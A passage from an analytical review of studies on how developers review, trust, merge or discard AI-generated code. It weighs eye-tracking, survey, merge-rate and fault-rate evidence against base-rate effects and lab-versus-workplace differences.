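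The other explanation is that Butler's label kept a human as the author and presented the AI as a tool. In Huang's study, the AI had written the code alone, so nobody was answerable for it. This could explain why Butler's results differ from Huang's, but not why they differ from Gai's, since Gai's supposed author was also an engineer who had used AI. Schilke and Reimann even found that people had less trust in a human who disclosed using AI than in an autonomous AI doing the same task, because it was unclear who was responsible.

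The distinction between AI help and AI authorship matters more as agents open pull requests themselves. None of these studies gave programmers the same code under both labels, so they don't measure how much the distinction matters. Butler and colleagues also note that their sentence differs from the standard line listing the AI as a co-author, which some coding agents now add to a change.

### Where reviewers look

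A label can change how people read code without changing the rating they give it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or Copilot came out, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

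Eye-tracking studies distinguish fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, from saccades, the quick jumps between them. Total fixation time indicates how long someone spends on a passage. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

Participants spent longer on code labelled as AI-written, but only when it was fairly complex, and the difference was negligible for very short passages. The label added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. Saccade length hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

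That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes saccades of the same length but has arguably been more thorough. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their own files but did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

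Besides naming the source, the label highlighted the code and included the instruction that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used that instruction in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check whether the code matched it. Participants might have looked just as long at a colleague's code with a highlighted note about its purpose.

In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 said they looked for different things when code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more checked style and consistency, because they expected the logic to be sound, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. One game developer said that if a person had written strangely complex code, there was probably a reason, but the same code from an AI would just look strange.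 Because the label affected reviewers differently, an average effect close to zero, such as the one at Microsoft, could hide opposite individual reactions.

Two other studies suggest that a label can lead people to check more. According to Khojah's summary of one of them, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), reviewers who thought a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. That is probably sensible, because a good test suite is a much better check than reading the code.

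*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 participants worked on AI-written code. Without help, they were bad at recognising that it came from an AI. When the researchers told them, the participants searched and verified more and repaired the code better, though the work was also more demanding. The better repairs make this the most encouraging result for labels, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the effect may wear off in a codebase where almost every change carries the same label.

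### What reviewers say they require

*Plausible Is Not Enough* instead surveys reviewers directly. Its 239 respondents, from 31 countries, answered matching questions about pull requests written by human developers and those mostly generated by AI. Overall, 64.9% said they start with less trust in the AI pull requests, 24.3% with the same trust and 10.9% with more. Most (61.1%) also said they require more evidence before approving AI changes.

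The kind of evidence changes too. The table gives the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves such a change and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
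| Pauses the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Pauses the review because tests are missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |

The first two rows are a little worrying, given how poorly Kaufman and Murali's programmers could tell correct code from incorrect code by reading it. If reviewers rely on their own reasoning in place of a good test suite, they could let through more faults and reject more sound code. But an AI's tests can be based on the same misreading of the task as its code, so reviewers have good reason not to treat them as proof. Respondents don't seem to be abandoning tests, since 65.0% said they run or inspect them to verify difficult logic in AI changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written changes.

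The question about uncertainty described part of a change that was "probably not wrong" but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. Many respondents would therefore block AI code that they think is probably correct. Under the cost model, this can be right when a fault would do a lot of harm, and a blocked change can still go through later. But if nobody returns to resolve the doubt, blocking the change has the same result as discarding it.

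Respondents said they could usually discuss a human's change with its author, while an AI's change might have nobody behind it who understood it. This would explain why worries about ownership doubled but worries about missing tests stayed the same. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which uses the same survey, respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. Their willingness to review a change depended partly on whether its scope was limited, its rationale fitted the project and its contributor responded to them.

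Almost half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI pull requests, yet the typical respondent in every experience group trusted AI one point less than humans on the five-point scale. This casts doubt on the idea that the penalty disappears once reviewers get used to AI. However, the survey asked about code that an AI had mostly generated, while the Microsoft label described a human who had used AI for help. Experienced reviewers may accept AI help but still be wary of code written mostly by AI.

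These are also opinions about two broad categories of work, and real AI pull requests may be larger, worse explained or more often faulty than human ones. Respondents saw the question about humans first, followed by the one about AI on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers.

### Does the label make people reject sound code?

Most of this evidence doesn't show whether programmers trust AI-written code too little or too much. Gai's and Butler's participants rated authors or code but did not decide whether to merge it, and Khojah's study measured attention. Huang's students accepted fewer pull requests from the machine, but a lower acceptance rate can come from catching more faulty code, rejecting more sound code, or both.

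Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, did separate the two errors. They asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes with a suggested revision, like those reviewers can make on GitHub, and to accept or reject it. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

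The "written by AI" label had no statistically supported effect on how often participants rejected correct revisions or accepted incorrect ones. Complexity had a clearer effect, since participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The researchers found no good evidence that this depended on the label.

This is the most direct test of whether the label causes false discards, and it provides no evidence that it does. It could still have missed a moderate effect. If about half of the participants saw a correct revision, fewer than 100 saw one under each label, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in rejection rates.

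The result also seems to conflict with the survey, in which most reviewers said they were stricter with AI code. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say. They may also have been thinking of large pull requests that nobody could explain to them, whereas Singh's participants judged a single suggested revision. None of these studies measured how often the label alone leads reviewers to reject sound code when an agent submits a whole pull request, the case in which they worry most about who is responsible for the code.

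## How often AI code is faulty and how often developers discard it

In an experiment, the researchers decide how much of the code is faulty. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study, for example, were wrong by design. In ordinary work nobody sets the fault rate, and a developer who deletes AI code rarely finds out whether it worked. Comparing published figures for how often AI code is faulty and how often developers discard it is a shortcut that can mislead. If developers discarded 40% of AI code and only 10% of it was faulty, they would seem to trust it far too little.

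The comparison is harder than it looks. There are many fault rates and several discard rates, and they mostly count different things.

### Fault rates for different standards

Researchers may count code as faulty if it doesn't run, if it refers to something that doesn't exist, if it fails a test, if it has a security hole, or if it passes every test but a maintainer still wouldn't merge it.

The best-known figures on invented packages are old. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In newer studies, Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted responses with any invented library feature, and Dasu and colleagues mostly asked models for things that could not exist. None of these studies measured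 how often current agents give developers invented packages in ordinary work. That rate is probably lower, because many agents now run their code and fix such errors before the developer sees it.

Agents correct their own errors, so the fault rate depends on when it is measured. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined the complete history of a 21,000-line Python program that Claude wrote over several weeks, with no human-written code or tests. A commit saves a change to a project's permanent history, so errors that Claude fixed before committing don't appear there. To find them, Leith searched the session logs for cases where a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed.

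Of 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code and ran tests, 15 involved a real error. Eight of the errors were in new tests, three were old tests that Claude had forgotten to update after a correct change, and four were in the program itself. Claude fixed all 15 before committing. The fault rate was therefore 14.3% for first drafts including tests, 3.8% for first drafts of the program alone, and zero for committed code. The zero doesn't count any errors missed by the tests, which Claude also wrote.

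Leith also had two AI graders compare about 3,900 of Claude's statements to the user with the code and its later history. One grader judged Claude right in 94.3% of simple factual statements, 91.1% of explanations of how the code worked, 89.3% of diagnoses of a problem's cause and 79.4% of proposed fixes. The last figure counts 107 proposals as errors only because the user did not adopt them, and without those it rises to 93.4%. Even with all proposals excluded, 23.0% of Claude's replies contained at least one mistake, so a developer who reads only the agent's summary of a change is relying on text that may be wrong.

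One reasonable-sounding proposal was to raise a limit in the program so that it would recover more values from long lists. The user asked Claude to test this first. Claude tried three settings on 752 lists, and none recovered any more values because something else was causing the program to miss them, so discarding the proposal was the right decision.

This was a single project built with one family of models. Passing tests is also a fairly low standard, because stricter tests can reject code that passed the first ones, as they did with 18.6% of the patches in Shen and colleagues' benchmark data. Maintainers are stricter still. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches for the same benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half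 of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers may reject a working patch because it is badly written, however, and the agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

The largest recent source on security is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static checker that flags possible security problems, on the code before and after each commit. When the agent had written at least 99% of the committed code, which many people call vibe coding, commits introduced 0.47 possible problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when the human had written all of it. At the higher rate, about one 50-line change in 40 would contain a flagged problem if the problems were evenly spread.

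Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a smaller gap when they ran the same checker on commits in 182 open-source projects and allowed for differences between the projects. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many problems per line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Some of the fourfold difference in *SWE-chat* may therefore come from the kind of project in which people let an agent write everything.

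| What counts as a fault | Rate | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Invented library feature | 8.1% to 40% | Responses from six mostly older models |
| Error in the program that a test exposed | 3.8% | Occasions when Claude wrote code and ran tests |
| Failure under stricter tests | 18.6% | Benchmark patches that passed the original tests |
| Maintainer would not merge it | About half | Benchmark patches that passed the original tests |
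| Possible security problem | 0.47 per 1,000 lines | Commits written almost entirely by an agent |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. The 10% in the earlier cost examples is plausible for some kinds of work and some standards, but far too low for others.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

The developers in *SWE-chat* had installed an open-source tool that logs their sessions with an agent and links them to commits. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit to track each line the agent wrote. In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of those lines reached a commit.

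Developers threw away only part of the other 40%. They deleted 29.8% of the agent's lines, and the agent itself overwrote 8.1%, often because the user had asked for something different. Developers presumably rewrote the remaining 2.7% by hand.

The first version of the data, from April, had a survival rate of only 44.3%. Agents may have improved, or developers may have become less strict, but the sample also changed. It grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

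Even 29.8% is an uncertain measure of what developers discard. Developers who abandon an agent's work entirely never commit the session log, so those cases are missing from the data. Some deleted lines might also survive in another form, although the researchers checked 100 deletions and found nothing similar had reappeared in 92. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

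Counting lines also gives long changes more weight than short ones. Suppose a developer keeps nine 20-line changes and deletes one 180-line change. They have discarded 10% of the changes but 50% of the lines.

In vibe-coding sessions, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the human and the agent both contributed to the commit. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's output may have suited the task better in the vibe-coding sessions, or users may have checked it less. The higher rate of security problems is consistent with less checking but doesn't prove it.

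Developers often respond to an AI agent's work in ways other than keeping or discarding it. In sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and had not yet changed any code. A developer who rejects a bad plan at that point avoids bad code, but the discard rate doesn't include that rejection.

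Older studies of completion tools found lower acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. Completion tools offer code constantly, often while the programmer is typing something else, so ignoring a suggestion is much less of a judgement on the code than deleting a finished change.

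*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, studied larger pieces of work. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and 75% said they read every line. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, so the developers may have been right to discard more than half.

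The developers in the trial also misjudged how AI affected their speed. They expected it to shorten the tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. In early 2026 METR reported that developers were probably faster with the newer tools, but that it could no longer measure the difference reliably because so many of them refused to work without AI.

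### Merge rates of agents' pull requests

Pull requests provide the largest samples of decisions about AI code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to fairly popular projects by August 2025. The table shows the share that the projects merged.

| Task | Claude | Copilot | Cursor | Devin | Codex |
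|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 75% | 61% | 74% | 71% | 92% |
| New features | 57% | 38% | 60% | 54% | 81% |
| Bug fixes | 57% | 42% | 68% | 43% | 82% |
| Average over all task types | 66% | 45% | 67% | 55% | 83% |

Some of the difference between Copilot's low merge rate and Codex's high one probably reflects the quality of the code, but it also depends on when the pull request is opened. If the developer looks at the code first and opens a pull request only for the good attempts, the bad ones aren't counted. Either tool's merge rate alone is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are prejudiced against AI or that they merge almost anything.

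Merge rates also depend on who submits the code. The projects in this sample merged about 59% of Claude's pull requests, when each task type is weighted by its number of pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a merge rate of 83.8% for 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Its sample included only people who had also submitted work to the same project without the agent. They were probably familiar to the maintainers and knew what the maintainers wanted.

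For comparison, the projects merged 91.0% of the pull requests that the same people had made without the agent. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the AI ones and 58.5% of the human ones went in without revision. Combined with the merge rates, this means that 46% of all the AI pull requests and 53% of all the human ones were merged exactly as submitted. If every revision or rejection counted as evidence of a fault, 47% of these developers' own pull requests would count as faulty.

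Of the revisions to the AI pull requests, 47.7% included bug fixes. If that figure is a share of the revised pull requests, about a fifth of the merged ones contained a bug that somebody fixed before the merge. These pull requests still count as accepted, so the merge rate is a poor measure of how often the agent's first version was good enough.

Developers can merge code without reviewing it carefully. In Rahman's sample, 90.6% of pull requests had no review comments, and for Codex the figure was 98.2%. A reviewer can read code closely without commenting, but some of these merges must have involved very little reading.

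### Why a higher discard rate doesn't prove aversion

Suppose, however, that somebody measured both rates properly, on the same 100 changes. Ten are faulty and the developer discards 40. At least 30 of the discarded changes must be sound, because there are only ten faulty ones to discard. More generally, if e is the fault rate and d the discard rate, the two errors must lie within these limits:

- false discards: at least d − e (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of d and 1 − e
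- false acceptances: at least e − d (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of e and 1 − d

In the example, between 30 and 40 changes are false discards and between zero and ten are false acceptances. One developer might catch all ten faulty changes and discard 30 sound ones. Another might discard 40 sound changes and merge all ten faulty ones. They have the same discard rate, but the second developer makes ten more errors of each kind.

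Even 30 false discards wouldn't prove that the first developer was averse to AI. Perhaps they asked the agent for three versions of each of ten changes, kept the best version of each and discarded the other 20. Another six changes might belong to a feature that the team cancelled, and four might duplicate work that a colleague had already finished. In that case, the developer would have discarded all 30 even if a person had written them. A developer who discards code for fear of faults may also be right to do so, since under the cost model it is sometimes better to discard code that is probably sound.

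A developer who would never ask a colleague to write the same function three times can have an agent do it in a minute. As code takes less effort to produce, developers could discard a larger share of it even if their trust in it doesn't change.

### The reasons developers give

Watanabe and colleagues read the discussions of all 92 Claude Code pull requests that the projects had closed without merging, to find out why.

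| Reason for closing | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 59 |
| Another solution replaced it | 11 |
| Its only purpose was to run automated checks | 5 |
| Flawed design, needless complexity or broken behaviour | 4 |
| Too large to review | 3 |
| Out of date | 3 |
| Nobody followed it up | 2 |
| Lack of confidence in AI code | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 4 |

Five of the 33 pull requests with some discussion failed because of technical flaws or distrust. The one classified as "lack of confidence" was withdrawn by its contributor, not rejected by a reviewer, over doubts about how to validate Claude's output. Another was rejected for real faults rather than out of fear, after someone complained that the code was "badly extracted and has some hallucinations" and broke the user interface.

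None of these studies separates out code that developers discarded purely for fear of hallucination, but Watanabe's table gives a rough range for pull requests closed over distrust of AI code in general. Such distrust accounted for 0.2% of the 567 pull requests if only the one explicit case counts, and 10.6% if it was also behind all 59 unexplained closures.

The true figure is probably well below that upper limit, because projects also closed 51 human-written pull requests from the same people. That leaves 41 extra closures that AI use might explain, and some of those could be due to the size and scope of the changes. The AI pull requests typically added twice as many lines (48 compared with 24), and 40% of them tried to do several things at once, compared with 12% of the human-written ones.

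However, by the time code reaches a pull request, the developer has already decided that it is worth submitting. The developer at the online shop deleted the tax change long before that point. *SWE-chat* records such deletions if the session ends in a commit, but it doesn't record what the developer feared.

Data from a large technology firm suggest that many rejections have little to do with the code. Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 suggestions from a completion tool there and trained a simple model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

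The researchers built the model from features that differed between accepted and rejected suggestions, including how often the developer and the project had accepted suggestions before, the time between suggestions, and the version of the programming software. None of these measures whether the suggested code is correct. Some developers may accept or ignore suggestions out of habit, although the tool may also work better for some people's tasks than for others'. In written feedback from 2024, developers complained that the tool was slow and interrupted them too often, so they may also reject correct suggestions that arrive at the wrong moment.

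### Faults that surface after a merge

False acceptances are easier to study than false discards because the code remains in the project, where other people can find its faults. Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in their 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when and why a later commit changed or removed each line.

Overall, later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human lines, but bug fixes accounted for more of the changes to agents' lines. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. After adjusting for project and file type, the rate of bug-fixing changes was 49% higher for agents' code (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%).

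The 4.0% is a share of lines, so it doesn't show what share of accepted changes were faulty. It could mean that every 50-line change later needed two lines corrected, or that one change in 25 needed a complete rewrite. It may also include correct lines that were altered during a bug fix, and it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no signature, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

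The higher correction rate could mean that reviewers trust agents too much, but equal scrutiny could also produce it. For example, reviewers might catch half of all faulty changes, whoever wrote the code, and never reject sound ones. If 10% of human changes and 15% of AI changes were faulty when submitted, 5.3% of merged human changes and 8.1% of merged AI changes would still be faulty. The AI rate would be about 54% higher even though reviewers trusted both equally. That higher rate might still be a reason for reviewers to examine AI code more closely.

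In the study, projects that merged more pull requests without a review changed agents' code more often, relative to human code. An extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges went with a difference of roughly 6%. This measure includes all later changes, not only bug fixes, and projects that skip reviews more often may differ in other ways too. Still, the result is consistent with reviews catching some of the faults.

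Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to code written by agents, and humans made the rest. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction were about 9% higher.

### What developers say about trust

Surveys seem to show that developers' trust in AI rose sharply within a year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, which the company compares with 31% the year before. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which announced the previous results, reported that use was rising while trust was falling. According to Tech.co's *Survey*, an article on those results, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% in 2024.

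Much of the jump probably comes from the answers on offer. The 2026 question let people choose when they trust AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
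| Not sure, or no use of AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under any of these conditions. Someone who trusts it only for low-risk tasks is included, but might well have said a year earlier that they distrusted its accuracy. Trust may have risen, but it is very unlikely to have risen from 31% to 87%.

Respondents' reported behavior fits these answers fairly well. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. When they develop with AI, 67% generate code in areas they already know, where they can presumably judge it best, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Daws (2026) likewise reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that manual checks still control what reaches production.

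Developers look less cautious in records of their actual work than in the Stack Overflow survey. Most of the pull requests in Rahman's sample had no written review, and in *SWE-chat*, vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But the survey and the records cover different people, so they don't show that developers claim to be careful and then merge everything. Anyone can take the survey, and Our World in Data notes that its respondents are not a random sample of developers. The *SWE-chat* developers were early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions.

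The most popular answer, given by almost half of the respondents, is that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. This is sensible if they then verify it, but the answer also doesn't show whether they do. A developer could feel reassured that a test would be easy to run, and merge the code without running it.

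## Where laboratory findings fail to carry over to professional programming

Most experiments on AI advice take place in conditions very different from professional programming. Participants see a lot of faulty advice in a short time, often have to accept or reject it without changing it, and lose little if they get it wrong. Some of these differences make programmers look more trusting than they would be at work and others less, so no single adjustment corrects for all of them.

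### Faults are rarer at work

Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong, and so were six of the 14 recommendations that Pitts and colleagues showed their students. Researchers include this many errors so that they can measure how often people catch faults without needing a very large sample. If only 5% of the code were faulty, someone who judged 20 pieces would see one fault on average.

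But the fault rate also affects which error people make more often, even if their judgement stays the same. Suppose a reader catches 49% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 26% of sound ones, as Kaufman and Murali's participants did with assertions. These are the average results for 1,000 changes:

| | Half the changes are faulty | 5% of the changes are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes discarded (49%) | 245 of 500 | 24.5 of 50 |
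| Sound changes discarded (26%) | 130 of 500 | 247 of 950 |
| Share of discards that are sound | 130 ÷ (245 + 130) = 35% | 247 ÷ (24.5 + 247) = 91% |
| Faulty changes kept | 255 | 25.5 |

The same reader seems to trust AI too much when half the changes are faulty and far too little when 5% are. False acceptances outnumber false discards about two to one at the higher rate, but false discards outnumber false acceptances almost ten to one at the lower rate.

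#### People miss more when there is less to find

The table holds the reader's two rates constant as faults become rare, but they probably change. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) made the target appear in 1% of searches instead of 50%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

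Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people set a higher threshold for reporting one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people distinguished targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the threshold, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift.

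Suppose the reader's threshold in code review rose by as much as Wolfe's figures imply, about 0.95 standard deviations if discrimination stayed the same. The reader would then catch only 16% of faulty changes but wrongly reject only 5.5% of sound ones. If 5% of the changes were faulty, false discards would fall from 247 to about 53 and false acceptances would rise from about 26 to 42.

Whether this result is worse depends on how much time each fault takes up. With the figures from the cost model, the higher threshold would save about 300 hours per 1,000 changes if each fault took up 20 hours, but lose about 150 if each took up 100. The size of the shift is only a guess, since it comes from experiments with pictures and with targets rarer than 5%.

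Professionals seem to be affected too. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional searchers, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also miss fake IDs when fakes are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a hospital study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

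An overall fault rate can also hide much rarer kinds of fault. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching ordinary bugs may miss the one change in a thousand that lets customers see each other's orders.

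Feedback may affect whether reviewers react to rarity in this way. In Caruso's analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous things into categories can shift the other way. In one experiment, people started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees a real fault might likewise start treating odd but harmless code as faulty, which would cause more false discards.

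The two effects don't always occur together. According to Caruso's summary of *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells when they got feedback, but their thresholds didn't shift significantly without it. Programmers get feedback within minutes when a test fails, but may wait months to learn about a security hole, so the visual-search results probably apply better to ordinary bugs than to security holes.

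Some laboratory studies do use realistic fault rates. In Skitka's flying task, where the aid was right 94% of the time, students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid would seem harmful if we looked only at the events where it failed.

### Programmers can test code and undo changes

People in a forecasting experiment can't test a forecast before deciding whether to use it. Developers can compile and run code, which should make them less likely to trust it either too little or too much, because a test can show that a suspicious-looking change works or that a fine-looking one doesn't. Experiments differ most from professional programming in this respect when participants could only read the code.

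If faulty code reaches customers, the team can often revert to the previous version. This limits the harm from false acceptances, though it doesn't prevent them, so it can be reasonable to accept more code. In the cost model, if quick reverts reduced the time lost to a fault from 100 hours to 20, merging code unread would take less time than discarding it.

Reverting a change only helps once somebody notices the fault. Tests can miss misread requirements, security holes and race conditions (faults that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, perhaps under heavy traffic). Reverting also doesn't refund customers the faulty code overcharged or retrieve stolen data.

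Reviewers seem to know that tests have these limits. The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of these changes.

| Type of change | Written by a human | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
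| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance change | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. Tests are fairly weak evidence that nothing else has changed, which may be why reviewers want a person to vouch for a refactoring. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the AI question always came after the human one and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

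### Developers can do more than accept or reject

Many experiments score a decision as either acceptance or rejection. At work, a developer can keep two of an agent's three files, rewrite a function or tell the agent what is wrong and ask for another version. Dietvorst found that people use an imperfect model more when they can adjust it, which suggests that developers with this freedom should discard good code less often.

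Counting each version of a change separately inflates discard rates, since a developer who rejects two versions and keeps the third has discarded 67% of the versions without abandoning the task.

Asking the agent to try again can increase false acceptances, though, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard. If the agent gets 10% of its attempts wrong, only about 1% of the changes that pass the good test suite from the cost model are faulty. If the task is so hard that half of the attempts are faulty, that share rises to about 9%. A developer therefore has more reason to look closely at a change that passes on the fifth attempt than at one that passes on the first.

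Reviewers can also postpone or skip a review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 64.9% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to do so. About half (51.0%) said the same of very large pull requests that hadn't been split up, and 13.4% said they review AI pull requests last. The code in a postponed pull request may be sound, and whether the delay becomes a false discard depends on whether the submitter returns with a better description.

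### Repetition, and tools that change

An experiment usually lasts an hour or two, while a developer may use the same tool for months. This should improve calibration, since the developer sees many more of the tool's successes and failures. But companies keep replacing the models behind these tools, so some of what the developer has learned may no longer be true.

Suppose a developer has seen 200 changes from a coding agent, 20 of them faulty. A new version gets only 4% wrong, and the developer sees 50 of its changes, two of them faulty. If they weigh all 250 changes equally, they expect 22 ÷ 250, or 8.8%, of the new version's changes to be faulty. That is above the cost model's 7% limit for merging changes unread when each fault takes up 100 hours, so a developer without a useful check would keep discarding code that they should merge.

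The developer isn't irrational, since they counted correctly and may not know that the model changed. Someone who gave the 200 old changes only as much weight as 20 new ones would expect 5.7% of changes to be faulty and would merge the code. But giving old evidence little weight is a mistake if the new version is much like the old one. Good experience can also go out of date, for example when an update makes an agent worse at one kind of work, and this leads to false acceptances.

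Long use could also make reviewers careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Human pull requests in the same projects didn't become easier to get approved, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. The study interprets this as habituation, meaning that reviewers increasingly approve by reflex.

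A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals and found that it was associated with the reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which makes general progress in AI a less likely explanation. The researchers had also predicted that reviewers' comments would show less effort over time, but their analysis of the language did not support this.

The figures also fit explanations other than carelessness fairly well. Reviewers who learn that an agent's code is usually sound should approve more of it, and they may also get better at telling the agent what their project needs. Disappointed reviewers may have stopped reviewing its work, leaving the more satisfied ones in the sample. Distinguishing carelessness from learning would require knowing how many of the additional approvals were faulty.

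Other data show human review of agents' code becoming more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests. Both trends could be real if projects review more of the agents' code while the most frequent reviewers of that code read each change less carefully.

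### Responsibility for the result

Participants in an experiment rarely have to fix the code they accept if it later fails. Professionals may have to, which should make them less likely to accept faulty code. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested the effect of accountability on students using an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flying task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors.

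The result was less clear with professionals. Mosier and colleagues also told some of their airline pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots are already used to answering for their decisions. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

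In some ways, programmers who own production code are more like the pilots than the students. They already know they are responsible for the code, so reminding them may have little effect. But their responsibility is less clear than a pilot's. A fault may surface months later, when the developer who requested the code, the reviewer who approved it and the team that maintains it can each blame the others.

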